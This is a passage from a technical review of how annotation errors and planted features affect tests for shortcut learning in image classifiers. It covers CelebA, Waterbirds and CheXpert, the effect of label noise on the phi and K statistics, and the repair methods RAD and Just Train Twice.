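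Mistakes by the expert do less damage, probably because they move the two averages closer together but leave the boundary between them in roughly the same place. When 20% of the expert's labels are wrong, the results show no real advantage over a simple weighted classifier, although Nadir and colleagues conclude that the method still beats it. The classifier scored 58.6%, and the standard deviation over five runs was 4.6 points. They also did not test errors that differ between groups, which is the kind the method makes on CheXpert.

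In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how the accuracy of predicted gender labels in CelebA differs between groups. Their simplest predictor, trained on a tenth of the validation set, was right for 97.0% of blond women but only 70.4% of blond men. An improved version, which kept the majority groups from dominating its training, was right for 95.1% of blond women and 83.6% of blond men. Blond women far outnumber blond men, so the extra errors on women would outweigh the gains on men. If these rates hold for the whole training set, minority purity, the share of blond people labelled as men who are men, would fall from about 59% to 51%.

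Despite this, GroupDRO trained with the improved labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.0%, compared with 88.5% with CelebA's own gender labels. In the last-layer experiments by Stromberg and colleagues, random flips that reduced purity to a similar level lowered accuracy by several points. The methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but the type of error may explain part of the contrast. A predictor mostly mislabels masculine-looking women. Giving those images more weight still helps the classifier learn that a masculine-looking face can go with blond hair, whereas giving more weight to randomly mislabelled blond women reinforces the link between blond hair and feminine-looking faces.

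### Errors that create an association

Suppose that half the birds in a dataset are waterbirds and half the backgrounds are water, with no link between the two. Each group then has 25% of the images. Now suppose that annotators record the background they expect for 20% of the images that contradict it, so that a fifth of the waterbirds on land get the label "water" and a fifth of the landbirds on water get the label "land". The matching groups grow to 30% each, the others shrink to 20%, and

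φ = (0.30 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.20) / 0.25 = 0.20

More generally, if annotators do this for a share q of the contradicting images, φ becomes φ + q(1 − φ), as long as classes and backgrounds are evenly split. In a dataset the size of the Waterbirds training set, a φ of 0.20 gives a chi-squared statistic of about 192, far above the threshold for significance, and a larger dataset would make the false result look more certain.

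Phi and mutual information would both show an association that isn't in the images. A linear probe could also give a misleading result. Even if the network's features held no information about the background, the probe could reach an AUC of 0.60 by using features of the bird to predict the background that annotators tend to record with it. The attribute models in OSCAR and counterfactual alignment could learn the same association from their training labels, though the real background would still be the better predictor if they can detect it.

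Annotation errors would probably not cause a false positive in a conditional dependence test, because it compares only images of the same class. If neither the true background nor the annotation errors are related to the model's answers among waterbirds, the test detects no dependence. The same is true of tests that measure accuracy gaps between backgrounds within a class. Both tests can still give false positives if the errors depend on something that also affects the model's answers. For example, annotators might guess "water" for dark photographs of waterbirds, which the model also misclassifies more often. The model would then appear less accurate on water backgrounds even if it never used the background.

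K would hardly change either. In the simplified calculation, where the bird's pixels give odds of 20 to 1, these errors move K by at most about 0.02 when there is no real association. K should work well even when 95% of the birds are on the matching background, because the errors remove images from the minority groups without adding any wrong ones. The true waterbirds on land keep about 25% of the weighted loss, whereas random flips of 5% would leave them with 12.6%. Errors in the other direction, such as blond women recorded as men, are the danger for K because they add wrong images to a minority group.

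Tests that swap or remove backgrounds don't need attribute labels for the original images, so these errors can't affect them directly.

### Attributes that nobody annotated

Bell and colleagues' version of ImageNetBG has no background labels, so each group is a whole class. The K of −0.01 they report for it is therefore not strong evidence against a background shortcut.

If the classes are equal in size, as in the original ImageNet-9 dataset, every image gets the same weight. The weighted loss is then the ordinary loss multiplied by a constant, which makes almost no difference to training with the Adam optimiser. The reweighted model and the ERM model are in effect two runs of the same procedure, so K should be close to zero however much they rely on backgrounds. The −0.01 is therefore not evidence that models ignore backgrounds.

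### Attributes that cover only part of the cue

Accurate labels can still describe the wrong feature. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the group labels in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the spurious correlations in the images. According to earlier studies cited in *Attention IoU* (2025), CelebA's unlabelled features include hair length and how much hair is visible. If blond women in the photographs tend to have longer hair than other women, a classifier could use length to recognise blond hair, and balancing the data by gender would not remove the correlation between the two.

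The device label in CheXpert has a similar problem because it covers every kind of medical device. Suppose 90% of the devices in patients with a collapsed lung are chest drains, but only 10% of those in other patients are. Group weights can balance the label so that half of each class has a device. Drains then appear in 45% of the patients with a collapsed lung and 5% of the others, and phi between drain and disease is still 0.46. The reweighted model can keep using drains, as the ERM model does. K is measured on patients with a collapsed lung but no device, where the drains that both models rely on are absent, so K could be low even if every label were correct.

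## Estimating and reducing missed shortcuts

The miss rate of a shortcut test is the share of models with a shortcut that the test fails to flag. Researchers can't count misses among ordinary models because they don't know for certain which ones use a shortcut, but they can plant one. They add a feature to the training images of one class, train a model, confirm that adding the feature to new images changes the model's answers, and then run the test. They also need control models without the planted shortcut to count false alarms.

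Such a count can't rule out a high miss rate unless it covers many models. If a test finds the shortcut in all of 20 independent models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still 14%. With five models, the bound is 45%. OSCAR gave a high ρ for all five of its heavily biased combinations of network and dataset, which is encouraging, but it could still miss many shortcuts.

### Tags, stripes and blur

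Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts to see whether explanation methods would reveal them. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. In the bone-age task, the researchers marked X-rays of children who had not reached puberty with a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

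To confirm that a model used the feature, the researchers added it to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. They then measured the share of these images that switched to the marked class. A model counted as using the shortcut if that share was above 85%. For a control model, the share had to be below 10% for every class and all three features. The researchers trained five models of each kind.

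They then tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution maps the pixels that influenced the model's answer. Concept activation, for which they used TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as the wrist, that the user defines with example images. Training point ranking lists the training images that most affected the model's loss on a given test image.

Adebayo and colleagues made three comparisons of the attribution maps, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the bone-age results. Guided Backprop often gave different scores from the other three methods.

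| Comparison of maps | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model against the planted feature, on images with the feature | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Shortcut model against control model, on images without the feature | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Control model against shortcut model, on images with the feature | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

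A high score in the first row is good, because it means that the map points to the shortcut when the user has an image that contains it. The maps did this for the tag but not for the blur. (Another table in the appendix, apparently of the same comparison, has scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur. The paper's text agrees with the low figures.)

The second row represents a user who doesn't know about the shortcut and looks only at ordinary images. A high score means the two models' maps look alike, so nothing would alert the user. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps fail here, but most of the scores are low on their own scale. Low scores don't prove that a user would notice a problem, since the maps of two control models trained from different random seeds might differ just as much, and the results tables don't include that comparison.

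The third row is about false alarms. In the dog task, the simple gradient map matched the tag with a score of 0.76 for a model that ignored the tag and 0.71 for a model that used it. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about which model relied on it.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. When the user tested only anatomical concepts, TCAV's scores for the shortcut model and the control model were statistically indistinguishable. Training point ranking responded to all three features, but only when the user chose a test image that contained the feature.

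Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Those who hadn't heard about possible shortcuts gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 if they saw none. After a warning, only the people using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. Explanations may have made the others a little more cautious, but a rating of 3 would not stop a faulty model from being used.

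The study doesn't give a miss rate because it reports similarity scores and significance tests, not how many models each method caught. Its shortcuts were also unusually strong. A test that misses a blur that can switch over 85% of answers would probably miss weaker cues too, but a test that finds the tag could still miss them.

Bell and colleagues varied the planted correlation in Waterbirds, which is close to such a trial of K, but they set no cut-off for K and so could not count missed shortcuts.

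### Shortcuts learned from a few images

Tests can miss shortcuts even when the annotations contain no errors. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few training images of one class in three standard datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. The pattern was either a small shape or fixed random noise covering the whole image. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of the class that had carried it in training rose by more than one divided by the number of classes.

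With the strongest noise pattern, three training images were enough to raise this score significantly in all six combinations of dataset and class, and in some cases one was enough. Patterns spread over the whole image were generally easier to learn than small ones.

Suppose someone had annotated the pattern and found it in three of 60,000 images, all from a class that makes up a tenth of the data. Phi between pattern and class would be 0.02, and mutual information about 0.0002 bits. The probability of all three images falling in that class by chance is one in a thousand, which is suspicious if someone tests a single attribute but unremarkable if they screen several hundred. Ordinary accuracy wouldn't reveal the shortcut either. Yang and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with between zero and 1,000 altered images, and accuracy on clean test images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across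 all of them.

K could make matters worse. The three images form their own group, so the formula gives each a weight of 60,000 / 3 = 20,000, and no training images from other classes have the pattern to counter them. The reweighted model would therefore be more likely than the ERM model to learn the shortcut, and K would be low or negative.

Yang and colleagues found a similar but inconsistent effect with natural features, rather than artificial patterns, in NICO++. They removed every training image with a certain setting, such as autumn, and then put back a few images of one object class. Then they counted how many test images of other objects in that setting the network assigned to that class. Putting back ten images changed the count significantly in five of nine trials.

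Stronger weight penalties and random noise added to the training inputs both reduced the shortcut with little loss of accuracy, but neither removed it. An auditor who suspects a particular cue would do better to add it to test images, as these researchers did, than to look for it in a table of group counts.

### Test sets that keep the correlation

A shortcut can also stay hidden because it gives the right answers on the test images. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this with the coloured digits. Models trained with several methods were accurate on data where colour agreed with the label 90% or 80% of the time, but did poorly where the relationship was reversed. Adding another set with 70% agreement to the data hardly improved accuracy on the reversed set, while adding one with a reversed relationship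 brought the worst accuracy much closer to the rest.

A model that uses only shapes can reach at most 75% accuracy, while a model that uses only colour is accurate as often as colour agrees with the label. The colour model still scores higher at 80% agreement and falls behind only when agreement drops below 75%, so the shortcut model can rank first even on a test set that differs noticeably from the training data.

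*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, argues that benchmarks meant to measure robustness often miss shortcuts. On many of them, models that do better on data like the training set also do better on the shifted data, which is called accuracy on the line. Standard training by empirical risk minimization (ERM) often scores best. If shortcuts were hurting these models, one would expect some improvements on familiar data to lower accuracy on shifted data. The paper derives conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a spurious feature. In its audit, most leading benchmarks showed accuracy on the line.

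The explanation is plausible, but the pattern alone doesn't prove it, because models without a shortcut would also improve on both kinds of data together. An auditor can at least calculate phi on the test set. If phi has the same sign and about the same size as in training, high average accuracy is no evidence against a shortcut, and only minority-group accuracies are informative.

### How flips raise the required sample size

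Significance tests miss real associations when the sample is too small. To detect a correlation φ at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning that the test succeeds four times out of five, an auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / φ²

images. For φ = 0.10 this is about 780. Random flips multiply an evenly split attribute's φ by 1 − 2p, so the requirement grows by 1 / (1 − 2p)². The last column shows how often an auditor with only 780 images would miss the association.

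| Flip probability | Phi after flips | Images needed for 80% power | Chance of a miss with 780 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 780 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.09 | 970 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1,230 | 39% |
| 20% | 0.06 | 2,200 | 61% |
| 30% | 0.04 | 4,900 | 80% |
| 40% | 0.02 | 19,600 | 91% |

Annotation errors can raise the required sample size more for tests that compare group accuracies than for tests that use phi. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of waterbirds on water and 85% of those on land, and 5% of the waterbirds in the test set are on land. With correct labels, detecting the ten-point gap takes about 2,040 waterbirds, including about 100 on land. Flipping 5% of the background labels raises this to about 3,180, because half of the waterbirds annotated as on land are then actually on water, which halves the measured gap. That is a 56% increase, compared with 23% for phi.

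More images restore a test's power but do not correct its shrunken estimate. With a million images at p = 20%, an auditor would be certain that φ is not zero but would still estimate it as 0.06. The same is true of K, which shrinks because the training weights are wrong.

### Estimating the flip rate and dividing it out

Bell and colleagues measured how flips affect K but didn't test whether re-annotation, division, extrapolation, a targeted audit or inferred groups could correct it. Any claim that these remedies would work is based on calculation or argument.

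The simplest remedy starts with a careful annotator relabeling a random sample of m images. The share of labels that change estimates p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). With 400 images and a true p of 20%, the estimate would usually fall between 16% and 24%. The estimate will be too high if the careful annotator also makes independent mistakes, and too low if both annotators make the same mistakes. The duplicate photographs in CelebA suggest that shared mistakes are common.

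The auditor can then divide the observed phi by 1 − 2p. A phi of 0.54 at p = 20% becomes 0.90. But uncertainty in p carries over to the corrected value. Flip rates of 16% and 24% would give 0.79 and 1.04, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The division also doesn't make a weak result significant, because it multiplies the estimate and its standard error by the same factor. With 780 images, a phi of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.036, and correcting for p = 20% raises these to 0.10 and 0.06.

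When the errors aren't symmetrical, the auditor can correct the group counts instead. Let f be the chance that land is recorded as water within a class, g the chance that water is recorded as land, and q̃ the share of the class recorded as water. The true share is

q = (q̃ − f) / (1 − f − g)

The auditor needs separate estimates of f and g for each class, so the careful relabelling has to include enough images from every annotated group.

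In the Waterbirds training set with 5% flips, 106 of 1,113 waterbirds (9.5%) have the label "land". The same formula, applied to land, corrects this to 5.0%, or 56 birds, which is the true number, but it doesn't identify which birds they are. The corrected count is enough for phi and for the accuracies of a finished model, because each annotated group is a mixture of true groups in known proportions. It isn't enough for K, because although the auditor could correct the comparison on the test group in this way, the reweighted model has already been trained with the wrong weights.

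### Extrapolating back to zero noise

When no simple formula exists, an auditor can use SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), a statistical method for handling measurement error. The auditor adds more flips, recalculates the statistic at each noise level, fits a curve, and extends it back to zero flips. This requires an estimate of the original p and assumes that the original errors were as random as the added ones.

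Flips combine by multiplication. If the labels already have a flip probability p and the auditor flips a further share r, the total p′ satisfies

1 − 2p′ = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2r)

In the simplified calculation of K for Waterbirds, where the bird's pixels give odds of 20 to 1, having 10% of the training labels wrong lowers K from its true value of 1.37 to 1.19. Flipping another 10% of the labels brings the total error to 18% and K to 1.05, while flipping 18% instead brings them to 24.4% and 0.96. These three noise levels are equally spaced in the logarithm of 1 − 2p′, and a quadratic curve through the K values on that scale estimates K at zero noise as 1.36. If 20% of the labels are wrong at the start, the same procedure raises K from 1.02 to only 1.28.

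Real values of K would be noisier because they vary between training runs. The quadratic extrapolation computes 3K₀ − 3K₁ + K₂, where K₀ is the value without added flips and K₁ and K₂ are the values with them. If each has an independent standard deviation of 0.05, the result has a standard deviation of about 0.22, which is as large as K itself for Animals vs. Plants. The auditor would have to train many reweighted models at each noise level and average the resulting values of K. Even so, SIMEX seems worth trying on K, since it needs no new theory and the ERM model can stay the same.

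### Auditing the small groups first

A cheaper approach is to start with the smallest annotated groups, where the misplaced majority images that lower minority purity are easy to find.

With 5% flips, the Waterbirds training set has about 350 images annotated as landbirds on water and 106 annotated as waterbirds on land. Checking these 456 images, less than a tenth of the set, and correcting their labels would move every misplaced majority image back to its own group. True waterbirds on land would again receive about 25% of the weighted loss, up from 12.6%, and K would return to about 1.37 in the simplified calculation. Three waterbirds on land would still be labelled as on water, but they do little harm among more than a thousand waterbirds that are on water. Checking 456 images chosen at random would fix only about a tenth of the errors and raise minority purity from 50% to 53%.

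How to check the labels depends on which way the errors go. When annotators record the background they expect to see, the missing minority images are in the majority groups, so checking the minority groups won't reveal the errors. The labels that SpurCon inferred for CheXpert had this problem. An auditor should therefore also check a random sample of images from the majority groups to estimate how many minority images they contain.

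### Finding minority images from a model's mistakes

Another option is to do without attribute labels in training. A model that relies on the background will misclassify many of the images where the background is misleading, so its mistakes can stand in for the minority groups. Stromberg and colleagues built a repair method on this idea and called it RAD, for Regularized Annotation of Domains. It works on the features from a trained network and needs only class labels for the retraining images:

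1. Train a linear classifier on the features with a very strong penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.
2. Mark every image that this classifier gets wrong as minority, and all others as majority.
3. Train a new linear classifier on all the images, counting each marked image c times.

The penalty in step 1 forces most weights to zero. Stromberg and colleagues argue that, on skewed data, the few features that keep nonzero weights will be the spurious ones. When they penalised squared weights instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 83.5% to 68.4%.

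The next table compares the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of RAD and methods that use attribute labels or class weights. CivilComments is a collection of online comments. The task is to recognise toxic comments, and the suspected shortcut is any mention of a minority. The last column gives the lowest tested flip rate at which RAD beat both upweighting and downsampling by annotated group.

| Dataset | RAD | Group weights, correct labels | Class weights only | RAD ahead from |
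|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 94.1 | 95.2 | 91.9 | 15% |
| CelebA | 83.5 | 86.1 | 73.9 | 10% |
| Waterbirds | 92.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 0% |
| MultiNLI | 68.5 | 74.3 | 65.1 | 10% |
| CivilComments | 81.6 | 81.1 | 81.5 | 0% |

According to the abstract, RAD performs better at 5% noise on several datasets, but downsampling still scored 84.1% on CelebA at that level. On CivilComments, class weights do as well as RAD, so the inferred minority examples seem to add nothing there. The CelebA and MultiNLI results are the most useful to an auditor because they suggest that attribute labels are worth using in training if fewer than about 5% to 10% are wrong.

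RAD still relies on some annotation. Stromberg and colleagues chose the penalties and the factor c using a separate set of images with correct attribute labels. They list tuning without such a set as an open problem.

They also used RAD to improve accuracy, not to calculate K. Its inferred groups could supply the training weights for K's reweighted model, so flipped attribute labels would not affect those weights. But using RAD to choose K's test group would be a mistake, because the ERM model will tend to do badly on images that a biased model gets wrong, whatever the reason. Almost any other model would look better on those images, so K would be high even without a shortcut. A small test set with carefully checked attribute labels would avoid this problem.

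### When the class labels are wrong

RAD can't distinguish an image that misleads the model from an image with the wrong class label. If a photograph of a gull over the sea has the label "landbird", a model that relies on the background will predict "waterbird", and RAD will count the prediction as a mistake and mark the image as minority.

In the simplified Waterbirds, 5% of each class is on the unusual background. If 10% of the class labels were flipped, a background-only classifier would disagree with the labels on the correctly labelled minority images (4.5% of the data) and the mislabelled majority images (9.5%). Only 32% of the images marked by RAD would be the minority images it is meant to find. The rest would have wrong labels, and RAD would multiply their weight. With c = 20, these mislabelled images would outweigh the correctly labelled majority images by more than two to one.

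*Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found this problem before RAD existed. It tested Just Train Twice, which retrains a network with extra copies of the images that a first network got wrong. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) later tested RAD. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent at different rates of class-label flips.

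| Dataset and method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Waterbirds, RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| Waterbirds, RAD after neighbour voting | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds, group weights with correct attributes | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
| CelebA, Just Train Twice | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| CelebA, RAD | 83.9 | 81.8 | 0 | 0 |
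| CelebA, RAD after neighbour voting | 83.9 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 79.5 |
| CelebA, group weights with correct attributes | 86.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 82.1 |

The Just Train Twice rows aren't directly comparable with the others because Oh and colleagues trained the whole network on noisy labels, while Stromberg and colleagues started from a network trained on correct ones. The decline within each row is still clear. At 20% flips, Just Train Twice had an average accuracy of 13.5% on Waterbirds, far worse than guessing, so it had mostly learned the wrong labels.

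Neighbour voting corrects noisy class labels before RAD is applied. For each image, it finds the k images with the most similar features and replaces the image's class label with the majority label among them. This corrects wrong labels as long as images of the same class cluster together, and noisier labels need a larger k. Minority images could lose correct labels, for example when a waterbird on land has features similar to those of landbirds. The high worst-group accuracies suggest that this was rare in these two datasets. Stromberg and colleagues doubt that voting would work as well on attribute labels, because training a network to separate classes doesn't require it to cluster images by background.

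Oh and colleagues select images on which the model is uncertain, rather than images it misclassifies. A model's uncertainty about an image doesn't depend on the image's recorded label unless the model has memorised that label, so they train with a loss that discourages memorisation. Their method, END, had a worst-group accuracy of 82.8% on Waterbirds with correct class labels and 81.8% with 30% of them flipped. The selection is still crude, as at most 30% of the images selected with these flipped labels came from minority groups, which make up 5% of the training data.

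RAD therefore suits datasets with poor attribute labels and good class labels, while group weights suit the opposite case. CelebA looks closer to the second, because annotators disagree about blond hair (the class) more often than about gender (the attribute). For CelebA, keeping the group weights and checking the 1,387 images labeled as blond men by hand is probably safer than switching to RAD.
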